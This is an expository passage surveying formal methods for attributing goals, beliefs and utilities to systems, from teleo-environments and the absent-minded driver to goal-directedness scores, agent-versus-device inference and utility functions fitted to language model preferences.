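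Determinism is also a poor sign of agency. A rock that always stays where it is passes the test for "always stay", and no other behaviour does as well. McGregor and colleagues call their theorem a kind of "no-go theorem" for attempts to recognise agents by checking that their behaviour is optimal for some task.

### Updating beliefs as if success had not occurred

After a system acts and senses something, the teleo-environment we attribute to it may need to change. McGregor and colleagues find that updating the system's beliefs by Bayes' rule, given what it did and sensed, requires an extra condition, which they illustrate with two environments called X and Y.

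On the first step, the system succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters X. Otherwise, it fails and enters Y. In X, it can succeed again by taking action A. In Y, it needs action B to succeed. Its sensors don't reveal which environment it is in. Suppose the right action always works.

The system should take B. If it is in X, it has already succeeded, so its choice no longer matters. If it is in Y, only B will help. Taking B raises the chance of at least one success to 1, while taking A leaves it at 0.9.

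Under ordinary updating, we would attribute to the system a 90% belief that it is in X. A system with that belief, trying to succeed from now on, would take A. To explain B, we also have to condition on the assumption that success has not occurred, even though the system can't know this and the assumption is probably false. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering.

They prove that it always works for perfectly rational systems. Suppose a system is optimal for some teleo-environment, but its behaviour after some sequence of events is not optimal for the updated teleo-environment. Then we could replace that part of its behaviour with something better and leave the rest unchanged. This would raise the overall chance of success, because the sequence has some chance of occurring without a success. But the system was already optimal, so this is impossible.

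We can also keep ordinary updating by changing the original attribution so that success can occur at most once. The three options compare as follows.

| Attributed belief after the first step | Probability of X | Chance of success with A | Chance of success with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value-laden filtering | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary updating, at most one success | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

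The second and third rows both lead to B, so either could describe a system that takes B. In one, the system is certain that it is in Y, while in the other it thinks it is probably in X but has nothing left to gain there. We therefore cannot tell from the choice of B even where the system thinks it is.

### The absent-minded driver

Limits on what a system can do change the result about randomness. The companion paper adapts a problem about a driver with no memory, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver wants to turn off at the second one. At each exit, the driver can't tell whether they have already passed any others.

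A driver who always continues never turns off, and one who always exits leaves too early. A driver who continues with probability $p$ at every exit succeeds with probability

$$p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 1/4. Tossing a fair coin at every exit is therefore the only optimal behaviour for a driver without memory.

The earlier proof fails because it replaces the random system with one that follows a list. The list would have to be "continue at the first exit, leave at the second". A driver with a memory could follow it and would always succeed, but a driver who can't tell the exits apart can't follow it.

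The same calculation produces the 0.8/0.2 system. Suppose success requires four left turns followed by a right turn, and the system has no memory. If it goes left with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p^4(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 0.8$, where the chance of success is about 8%. The system then behaves as if its goal is to turn right on every fifth move but it can't count its moves.

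A 0.8/0.2 split is the only optimum for this goal, but the same is true of other goals. For example, if success requires eight left turns and then two right turns, the best probability of going left is also 0.8. The explanation also assumes that the system can't count its turns, which its behaviour doesn't confirm. A system that could count would do much better at either task by following the sequence. Whether the system needs better steering or a counter depends on whether it slips or forgets.

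The driver also can't update in the way described above. Once the driver has passed the first exit, value-laden filtering turns the task into "leave at the next exit", so the best behaviour is to leave with probability as close to 1 as possible. But the driver still tosses a fair coin. We can therefore attribute the original task to the driver at the start, but not a belief that changes as the journey progresses.

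The companion paper gives a sufficient condition for updating to work in a limited class of systems. For any two systems in the class and any history both could produce, the class must contain a third system that acts like one of them but switches to the other's behaviour after that history. The class of deterministic systems satisfies this condition, but the class of systems without memory doesn't, because a system needs memory to switch after a particular history.

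### Requiring internal states to act as beliefs

So far, the attributed beliefs only have to fit the system's behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also require them to fit what happens inside the system. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the current state and has to infer it from sensor readings.

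Biehl and Virgo assume that we know the system's internal states and how they change. Each input moves the system to a new state, possibly at random, and the current state determines its output. To interpret the system, we imagine a POMDP and assign to each internal state a belief about the hidden state of this imagined world. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

- **Consistent beliefs.** When an input moves the system to a new internal state, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives.
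- **Optimal actions.** In every internal state, the output must be the best action for the belief assigned to that state, where "best" refers to expected discounted reward.

Their example uses a decision problem published by Sondik in 1978. The system's internal state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1. The system outputs action 1 if $m$ is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. In the interpretation, $m$ is the probability that the imagined world is in state 1 rather than state 2.

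We can check one step by hand. If $m = 0$, the system is certain of state 2 and takes action 1. In the imagined world, this leads to either state with probability 1/2. Input 1 then has probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2, so after this input Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of

$$\frac{\frac12 \times \frac15}{\frac12 \times \frac15 + \frac12 \times \frac35} = \frac14.$$

The system's own rule for this case, $m' = 15/(6m+20) - 1/2$, also gives 1/4. The rule doesn't refer to belief, but it gives the same result as a Bayesian reasoner would.

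These conditions rule out some systems. Suppose a machine produces the 0.8/0.2 behaviour by tossing an internal coin that moves it to a "left" state or a "right" state. The coin is not an input, so Bayes' rule gives the same belief for both states. But the definition assigns one best action to each belief, and the two states lead to different actions. The machine therefore has no consistent interpretation, although every behaviour has a teleo-environment. If the definition allowed any of several equally good actions, we could again describe the machine as indifferent.

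Now suppose another machine works through a very long list of lefts and rights, starting at a random place. The list is 80% lefts, in no obvious order. From outside, we might never notice the difference. This machine does have an interpretation. We imagine a world that works through the same list, assume the machine knows the world's place in it, and give a reward for each output that matches the current entry. This works for any machine whose current state and input determine its next state, because we can always imagine a world that mirrors the machine.

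Knowing the internal states therefore rules out many attributions, but not the trivial ones. Requiring exact Bayesian updating can also favour the wrong systems, since it excludes a person whose reasoning is good but approximate and admits the machine with the list. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition does not cover approximate reasoning and say they made their assumptions for precision, not realism.

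They also point out that beliefs can be consistent without being correct. A system may update perfectly within a model that has nothing to do with its surroundings. Their approach differs here from most work on the free energy principle, which derives a system's model from its actual environment. To know whether a system is mistaken, we need to describe its beliefs separately from the facts.

### Utilities over whole histories

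Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had earlier argued less formally for a similar conclusion. He was responding to coherence arguments, which hold that a capable agent will act as if it maximised expected utility, because otherwise it would give up things it values and get nothing in return.

Suppose a collector pays a penny to exchange a stamp for a coin, another to exchange the coin for a medal, and a third to exchange the medal for the original stamp. The collector ends up with the same stamp and three pence less. A capable agent should avoid such losses, and from this some people have concluded that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes being goal-directed as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

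Shah argued that this does not follow. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, his reason is that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. For example, the collector may value going round in circles.

For a deterministic policy, we can write such a function down. It gives the system one point each time it does what its policy prescribes after the history so far, and none otherwise. No other policy scores as many points. If a deviation could prolong the system's life and earn it more points later, we can stop giving points after the first deviation, as the test for a deterministic system does. For the 0.8/0.2 system, we would have to give both exits equal points, and then every other policy would score just as well.

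Some critics respond by restricting what a utility function may depend on. If the collector's utility depends only on their current possessions, the coin must be worth more than the stamp, the medal more than the coin, and the stamp more than the medal. No utility function can satisfy all three conditions, so the collector's behaviour now refutes the hypothesis. The two-room example worked the same way when the reward could depend only on the current room.

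But the restriction excludes goals that people have. Someone who wants to keep a promise cares about what happened earlier, not only about how things are now. The observer also has to decide which outcomes count as the same. If a stamp on Monday and a stamp on Wednesday count as different possessions, the collector's choices no longer form a circle.

Another response is to prefer goals with simpler descriptions. "Win the game" is short and explains an enormous number of chess moves, while a utility function that lists the right move for every position is as long as the behaviour itself. This is a good reason to prefer "win the game" to the list. But the trivial explanation can also be short, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, if the utility function runs the chess player's own program and rewards the moves it picks. To exclude it, we have to restrict what the description of a goal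 may contain, for example by not letting it refer to the policy.

Grace argues, against Shah, that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. This is a claim about how systems change, so it is compatible with the fact that any behaviour fits some utility function. Suppose we reward the collector for having more money at the end of the year, and replace the collector's habits whenever the money runs down. The circular trades will probably disappear, and we would have good reason to expect behaviour that aims at money, because we know how we selected the collector. Someone who saw only the final policy could still explain it by a taste for exactly the trades it makes.

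### No ranking of attributions

McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't yet determine which attributions are better or more natural, only which are consistent. By Dennett's test of predictive success, the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. The framework allows, for example, the attribution that a system believes it must act exactly as it does or fail, though they suspect that such a belief will rarely if ever help to explain a real agent's behaviour. One way to rank attributions would be to score their predictions.

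McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer may lie in bounded rationality. The example of the forgetful night watchman suggests why. His 80% was unexplained until we took his limited memory into account, which made it the best solution to a definite task. To apply this to other systems, we would have to know their limits, which the framework describes only as a set of behaviours a system is capable of.

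A teleo-environment also leaves out how a system represents what it believes. Believing that a jar contains seven biscuits is different from believing that the square of their number is 49, although both are true in the same circumstances. Someone who has been told only the square may take longer to say how many biscuits there are, or get the number wrong. A teleo-environment describes the jar the same way in both cases, so it can't explain the delay or the mistake.

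## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Every behaviour fits some goal, so it is more informative to ask how much a particular goal helps us predict a system. A goal that doesn't improve our predictions scores zero, even if everything the system does is consistent with it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls its version of this score maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8.

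### Scoring the mouse

The calculation has five steps:

1. **Build a causal model.** This describes which variables influence which others. The position of the cheese influences the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether it gets the cheese.
2. **Choose a candidate decision and utility.** Here the decision is the move, and the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
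3. **Find the most random policies.** The mouse's expected utility could be anything from −1 to 1. For each of these values, we find the policy with the highest entropy that attains it.
4. **Pick the best predictor.** Among these policies, we take the one with the highest log-score, which is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse actually does.
5. **Subtract the log-score of uniform choice.** What remains is how much the goal improves on a coin toss.

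For a single decision with $n$ options, the score of a policy $\pi$ for a utility function $U$ is therefore

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} E_\pi\left[\log \pi'(a|s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right],$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over the policies from step 3. If there are several decisions, we add up their terms.

Step 3 includes policies at every level of skill, so a clumsy system can still have a goal. We use the most random policy at each level to avoid assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and skill. For example, if only one of three exits leads to food and the system takes that exit 80% of the time, the most random policy takes each of the other two 10% of the time, because neither leads to food.

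These policies follow the softmax rule, with a rationality parameter $\beta$ in place of $1/T$. For the mouse, the probability of going towards the cheese is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}},$$

which equals 0.8 when $\beta = \ln 2$. The log-score of this policy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss has a log-score of −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese is perfectly predictable with an infinite $\beta$. Its log-score is 0, and its goal-directedness is 0.69, the highest possible value for one choice between two options.

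We can read the score as evidence for the goal over pure chance. After ten trials, the 80% mouse's behaviour will typically be about 7 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under coin-tossing. For the perfect mouse, the factor is 1,024. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they provide more evidence, so we can't directly compare scores from different tasks.

With a finite record, we replace the expectation with an average over the observed choices. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but that is true only if we fix $\beta$ in advance. Fitting $\beta$ to the record makes the estimate too high on average. For example, a system that chooses left or right by tossing a fair coin has a true score of 0 for the goal of being on the left, but the average estimate from ten tosses is 0.05. The bias shrinks as the record gets longer.

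### What changes the score and what doesn't

Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving $\beta$ gives the same policies. If we fixed $\beta$ at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the perfect mouse's log-score from −0.13 to −0.018, although only the units had changed.

The score is zero for a goal the system can't influence. If the utility depends only on the weather, all the mouse's policies have the same expected utility. The most random of them is uniform choice, so assuming this goal predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than assuming it chooses uniformly at random.

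Maximising a utility and minimising it give the same score, because $\beta$ can be negative. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because the score measures how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. They suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, if we want to distinguish the two. But we still couldn't tell from a negative score whether the mouse dislikes cheese or wants it and misreads the smell.

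### Searching for the utility function

If we don't know what a system might want, we can choose some target variables and take the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. For the mouse, the only target variable might be whether it gets the cheese. Apart from changes of scale, there are three utility functions to try: wanting the cheese, wanting to miss it, and indifference. The first two score 0.19 and the third scores 0.

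Larger problems need an algorithm. For a known utility function, MacDermott and colleagues start with some value of $\beta$ and compute the softmax policy, taking later rewards into account when decisions are sequential. They then compare this policy's expected utility with the system's, raising $\beta$ if the system does better and lowering it if the system does worse. At $\beta = 0.5$, the model of the mouse has an expected utility of 0.46. The real mouse has 0.6, so $\beta$ has to rise to ln 2. The log-score has a single peak as a function of $\beta$, so this procedure can't get stuck at the wrong value.

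When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network and $\beta$ together. This search can stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score. Both algorithms also require us to run other policies in the system's environment, so a record of the system's behaviour is not enough.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms on a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner, and wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. Its reward is 10 in the goal square at the top right, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment they mixed the agent's policy with random moves, and in the other they enlarged the goal region, which makes the task easier.

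| Policy | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found for any utility over squares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% random | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal region of length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal region of length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal region of length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

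Both scores fall as the policy becomes more random, but for the 10% random policy, being free to choose the utility function raises the score more than tenfold. A likely reason is that the softmax rule makes mistakes that lose a lot of utility rare, while the random moves don't depend on how much utility is lost by falling off the cliff. Under a different utility function, these mistakes can lose less utility.

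In the other experiment, the score for the actual reward mostly falls as the goal region grows, because more policies do well by accident. The score for the best utility function stays high. The optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the reward it was optimised for. With one goal square, the search found a lower score than the actual reward gives, which shows that the search gives only a lower bound on the best score.

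### Agents and devices

A model can easily predict behaviour better than uniform random choice does, even without using a goal. For example, we can perfectly predict a system that always turns left without giving it a goal. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) therefore compare goals with mechanical rules in *Agents and Devices*.

We can describe a system as a device, by its responses to inputs, or as an agent, by what it optimises. Both descriptions fit a thermostat about equally well, since "if it is too cold, start heating" is as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". For a network that plays go, the device description is a very long list of weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win", is short. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't.

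Before seeing any behaviour, Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices a probability of 1/2 each and divide each half among specific hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that the agent hypotheses give to the observed behaviour, weighted by their priors, and $M_d$ is the same average for the devices.

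In the most general version, the devices are all possible computer programs, with the usual simplicity prior. A device can then contain a general planning program together with a goal, so describing any agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits. This limits how strong the evidence for an agent can be. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises computing time, including the time devices spend planning. But this framework doesn't penalise agents for planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal's description.

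Their experiments use a simpler version on a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it with probability $1 - \epsilon$, with a uniform prior on the error rate $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. There are 24 such combinations, each with its own unknown probabilities for the four possible moves.

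The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the observed moves, so the lower number marks the better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

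The straight path favours an agent over a device by about 940 to 1, and the inefficient path does so by about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the second balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. The random system has a 92% probability of being a device, but this is misleading because choosing uniformly among four moves gives a value of 138.6, which is better than the value for either explanation. The method compares only agents and devices, so it can't show that neither description helps.

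### How the list of goals affects the result

If the junction never changes, we cannot use this comparison to tell a device from an agent. A device goes left with an unknown probability, and an agent that wants to be on the left has an unknown error rate. With uniform priors on both, the two hypotheses give the same probability to every sequence of turns, so the probability that we are watching an agent stays at its initial 1/2 however long we watch.

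Varying the situation helps, but the result then depends on which goals we consider. Suppose we watch a mouse and another system for 20 trials each, with the cheese on the left in 10 trials and on the right in 10. The mouse goes to the cheese 8 times out of 10 on each side. The other system has a habit of turning left, and goes left 8 times out of 10 wherever the cheese is. Each device is a rule that gives a separate probability of going left for each position of the cheese.

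| Goals considered | Score of the mouse | Score of the habit | Probability that the mouse is an agent | Probability that the habit is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting cheese | 0.19 | 0 | 71% | 6% |
| Getting cheese, or being on the left | 0.19 | 0.19 | 55% | 55% |

Both methods separate the mouse from the habit when cheese is the only goal on the list, but neither does once we add "being on the left". The mouse becomes less likely to be an agent because the two goals now split the prior probability that was all on cheese. The score of MacDermott and colleagues has no such penalty because it uses only the best goal on the list, so adding goals can raise it but never lower it.

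We can widen the list further by allowing any utility function that depends on both the side and the cheese. Consider a third system, which goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 when the cheese is on the left, but goes to either side with equal probability when the cheese is on the right. This system scores 0.05 for cheese and 0.05 for being on the left. It scores 0.10 for a utility function that is higher for reaching the cheese when the cheese is on the left, and equal for both outcomes when the cheese is on the right.

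If the utility can depend on everything the system sees and does, we can invert the softmax rule to reproduce exactly any policy that gives every option a nonzero probability. The score is then the logarithm of the number of options minus the entropy of the choice. It measures only how predictable the system is, so every deterministic policy gets the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think scoring a language model on the text it produces wouldn't be very insightful. They recommend leaving the system's actions out of the target variables. In a small world this may not be enough, since we can tell which way the mouse went from the side it ends up on.

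A list of possible goals that is too short causes the opposite problem. Orseau and colleagues studied a system that heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. If agents must keep the same goal, the system looks like a device, because the value for a device (64.5) is lower than the value for an agent (92.1). If agents can occasionally change their goal, the value for an agent drops to 30.3, and the system looks like an agent. The wall-following system might also have looked more like an agent if the list had included "avoid walls", but it contained only the four balloons.

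MacDermott and colleagues accept this dependence. They interpret the score as a measure of how much evidence the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal. The system may be pursuing something we didn't think to measure.

### Why a high score does not identify the goal

Suppose cheese relieves the mouse's hunger nine times out of ten, and nothing else does. The mouse then scores 0.19 both for getting cheese and for relieving hunger. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome. This is because giving each earlier outcome the average utility of what follows from it predicts the same behaviour. So a system that pursues something next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow's outcomes. This helps us detect goals early, but we can't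 tell from the score whether the system wants the earlier outcome for its own sake.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how specific the mouse's goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only cheese that it can eat right away. These goals get the same score if they predict the same behaviour in every trial. We could tell some of these goals apart by replacing the cheese, but there will always be finer distinctions that we haven't tested.

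Rajcic and Søgaard also object that in a grid without cheese, all behaviour is optimal for getting cheese, so walking at random would count as pursuing it. The score avoids this because no policy can affect the outcome, so every policy scores 0. They reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed. But 0 is the right score if we want to know whether the goal helps us predict anything.

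The objection about other agents is harder to answer. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, the first mouse's best move depends on what it expects the second to do, which may depend on what the second expects of the first. A mouse that moves away from the cheese could be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Some models represent this reasoning, but the computation needed to solve them grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

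Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores measure the fit between a system and a formal model rather than an objective property of the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that we can measure agency only relative to a frame of reference. The scores still aren't arbitrary, because two observers with the same data should get the same result once we have fixed the variables, utility functions and environment. But they need to report these choices along with the score.

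The score depends on the environment as well as the list of goals. Suppose the rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could have had any of ten sizes, only one of which fits. If we treat its size as a decision, the rock gets the maximum score of ln 10 = 2.3 for blocking the pipe. But if the pipe can have any of ten widths, each equally likely and each matching a different size of rock, the rock fits one time in ten. A randomly chosen size would fit just as often, so the rock's score drops to 0.

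Repeating the calculation under different conditions thus adds the interventions that Kenton and colleagues use to define agents. Their definition requires labelling some variables as mechanisms, so two diagrams of the same situation can give different answers. The score needs no such labels and comes in degrees. But MacDermott and colleagues have not yet extended it to interventions, which they consider its main drawback. Without interventions, two almost identical policies can have very different scores, because a different first move can lead to a part of the environment where different choices matter.

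### Separating willingness from ability

A clumsy system and a half-hearted one may do equally badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by asking how fully a system uses the abilities it has. They define goal-directedness as

$$\frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0},$$

where $R$ is the system's average return on a task, $R_0$ is the return from random choice, and $R_c$ is the best return possible with the system's abilities. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines an "intention quotient" that instead compares the system's chance of reaching a goal with the lowest and highest chances any policy could have. It assesses separately how much the system's actions matter, since there is little evidence of intention if they make hardly any difference.

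For mice that are able to find the cheese every time, the three measures give the following results.

| Chance of getting the cheese | Maximum entropy score | Everitt and colleagues' measure | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

If the second mouse's sense of smell indicates the right direction only 80% of the time, the mouse is doing as well as it can, and its value on Everitt and colleagues' measure rises from 0.6 to 1. The other two values stay the same.

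Everitt and colleagues applied their measure to language models by giving them tasks with up to five simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They used the errors from this test to simulate how high a tower the model would build if it measured just as carefully in the main task.

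They tested eight models in March and April 2025 and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little. These models are now old, so the results are more useful for judging the method than current systems. The method assumes that we have identified the relevant abilities. A model might measure blocks well and build towers well but be unable to keep track of both, and this would look like a lack of motivation. And if a model stops early because it also prefers short answers, the measure shows that it isn't fully pursuing the assigned goal but doesn't identify the other preference.

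*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* provides an example of such a competing influence. It studies how GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigates a grid to reach a goal square. Some grids contained a useless key, with no door to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. It may have learned from games that keys lead to progress. Adding the key to the target variables would let us see a pattern in these moves, which we would treat as noise if we scored only the goal square.

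Mistaken beliefs can also make a system look less goal-directed than it is. The same study trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the language model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were inefficient on the real grid were efficient on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with a wrong idea of where things were. However, the reconstruction identified only about 70% of the squares correctly, and the model's moves usually fitted the real grid better than the map, so some of the agreement may be a coincidence. It is also unclear whether the model uses this information to choose its moves, because the moves did not change when the internal activity was altered in a single layer at the positions used for the reconstruction.

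*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead proposes measuring goal-directedness from the internal workings of a policy. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such a measure can work in general, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the networks' weights to a classifier, which guessed the task no better than chance. But the classifier saw only raw weights, and the networks sorted data points without acting in any environment. A method that records how a network's internal activity changes with its situation has more information to use.

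## Utilities fitted to the choices of language models

Choice probabilities are much easier to measure for a language model than for a person or a mouse, because an experimenter can ask the model the same question thousands of times without any answer affecting the next. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used such probabilities to fit utility functions to 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

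### Fitting 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they showed a model two outcomes, A and B, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times, then swapped the two outcomes and ran it ten more times. An outcome's choice probability is the share of the 20 answers that favour it.

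There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they compared only some. After a random first batch, an algorithm repeatedly fitted the utilities and chose new pairs, favouring pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and few earlier comparisons. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) avoids this selection by using only 144 scenarios and comparing all 10,296 pairs.

The fitted model is called Thurstonian, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome's utility is a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The difference between two draws is also normally distributed, so $x$ beats $y$ with probability

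$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{d_{xy}}\right), \qquad d_{xy} = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose the utility of a kayak has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the utility of ten dollars has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The kayak is then preferred 84% of the time. If the standard deviation for the kayak were 2.4, it would be preferred only 65% of the time.

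Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities to some of the comparisons and used them to predict the models' choices in the rest. These predictions became steadily more accurate as models got larger. Larger models also had clearer preferences and fewer cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, under 1% of the sampled triples were cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", and proposed a research programme to analyse and control them.

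### What the fit could have ruled out

With 500 outcomes, the Thurstonian model can fit poorly, because its 998 free parameters have to account for up to 124,750 probabilities. It can't fit a cycle, since the outcome with the higher mean must be chosen more than half of the time. It also can't fit choices of x over y and y over z 90% of the time each, but x over z only 60% of the time. Those choices violate moderate transitivity, which the model has to satisfy because the square root in its formula acts as a distance between outcomes, making it one of the models that He and Natenzon study.

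Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles. If a coin toss decided the winner of each pair, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, so a rate below 1% is strong evidence of a common order. But their accuracy measure only checks whether the predicted winner is correct. If the utility model gives an outcome a 90% chance of being chosen and the true figure is 60%, the prediction still counts as correct. Accuracy therefore tests the order of the outcomes much more than the assumed noise.

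Choices can follow a consistent order without reflecting a goal. If a program always picked the longer description, its choices would contain no cycles and a utility model could predict them perfectly. Utility models can also fit answers to factual questions. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open language models which of two US cities has more people. A single ordering of the cities was enough to describe the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B. The number this fit assigns to a city summarises the language model's answers about the city's population, and we would not conclude from it that the language model wants cities to be large.

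### Other utilities that fit the same answers

If a model always gives the same answer to each question, any increasing transformation of its utilities fits equally well. If its answers vary, the size of the utility differences depends on the assumed noise distribution. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) gives every outcome a standard deviation of 1, so the kayak that wins 65% of the time has an advantage of 0.56 over ten dollars, instead of 1. A logistic distribution would be hard to distinguish from the normal one, because the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point after rescaling, while the standard error from 20 answers is about 11 points for a probability near 50%.

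Mazeika and colleagues also checked the scale separately by eliciting preferences about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If the fitted scale is right and the model maximises expected utility, a lottery's utility should equal the average utility of its two outcomes. The discrepancy shrank as models got larger, which is better evidence for the scale than accuracy on pairwise choices.

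The most widely discussed results are exchange rates. By Mazeika and colleagues' estimate, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To get such rates, they fitted a curve for each country,

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b,$$

where $N$ is the number of lives, and calculated which numbers have equal utility. If two countries' curves have the same slope $a$ and differ in height by $g$, the exchange rate is $e^{g/a}$. A height difference of 0.5 gives a rate of 2.7 when $a$ is 0.5, but 12 when $a$ is 0.2. If the answers depend only weakly on the number of lives, small errors in the fitted utilities can therefore produce dramatic rates.

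Exchange rates have the advantage of not depending on the units of utility. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that puts weights on its own payoff, on the environment and on inequality. Multiplying all three weights by the same number leaves the exchange rates unchanged. We can't infer that number from the agent's choices, so the weights add up to one only by convention.

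### Option order and neutral answers

GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000, and always took the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always picking "A" when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns the "A" answers into a 50% probability for each option. This averaging also made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

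However, a strong habit of picking option A can hide a preference. Suppose a model follows the softmax rule at temperature 1, the car's utility is 1 higher than the money's, and being option A adds 5. The model then picks the car 99.8% of the time when it is option A and 1.8% of the time when it is option B. The average is 51%, which looks like indifference, although without the habit the model would pick the car 73% of the time. Ten answers in each order would rarely reveal the preference, but the exact probabilities would, and an experimenter can often read them directly from a language model. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the probabilities of the first token in both orders to measure choices between tasks.

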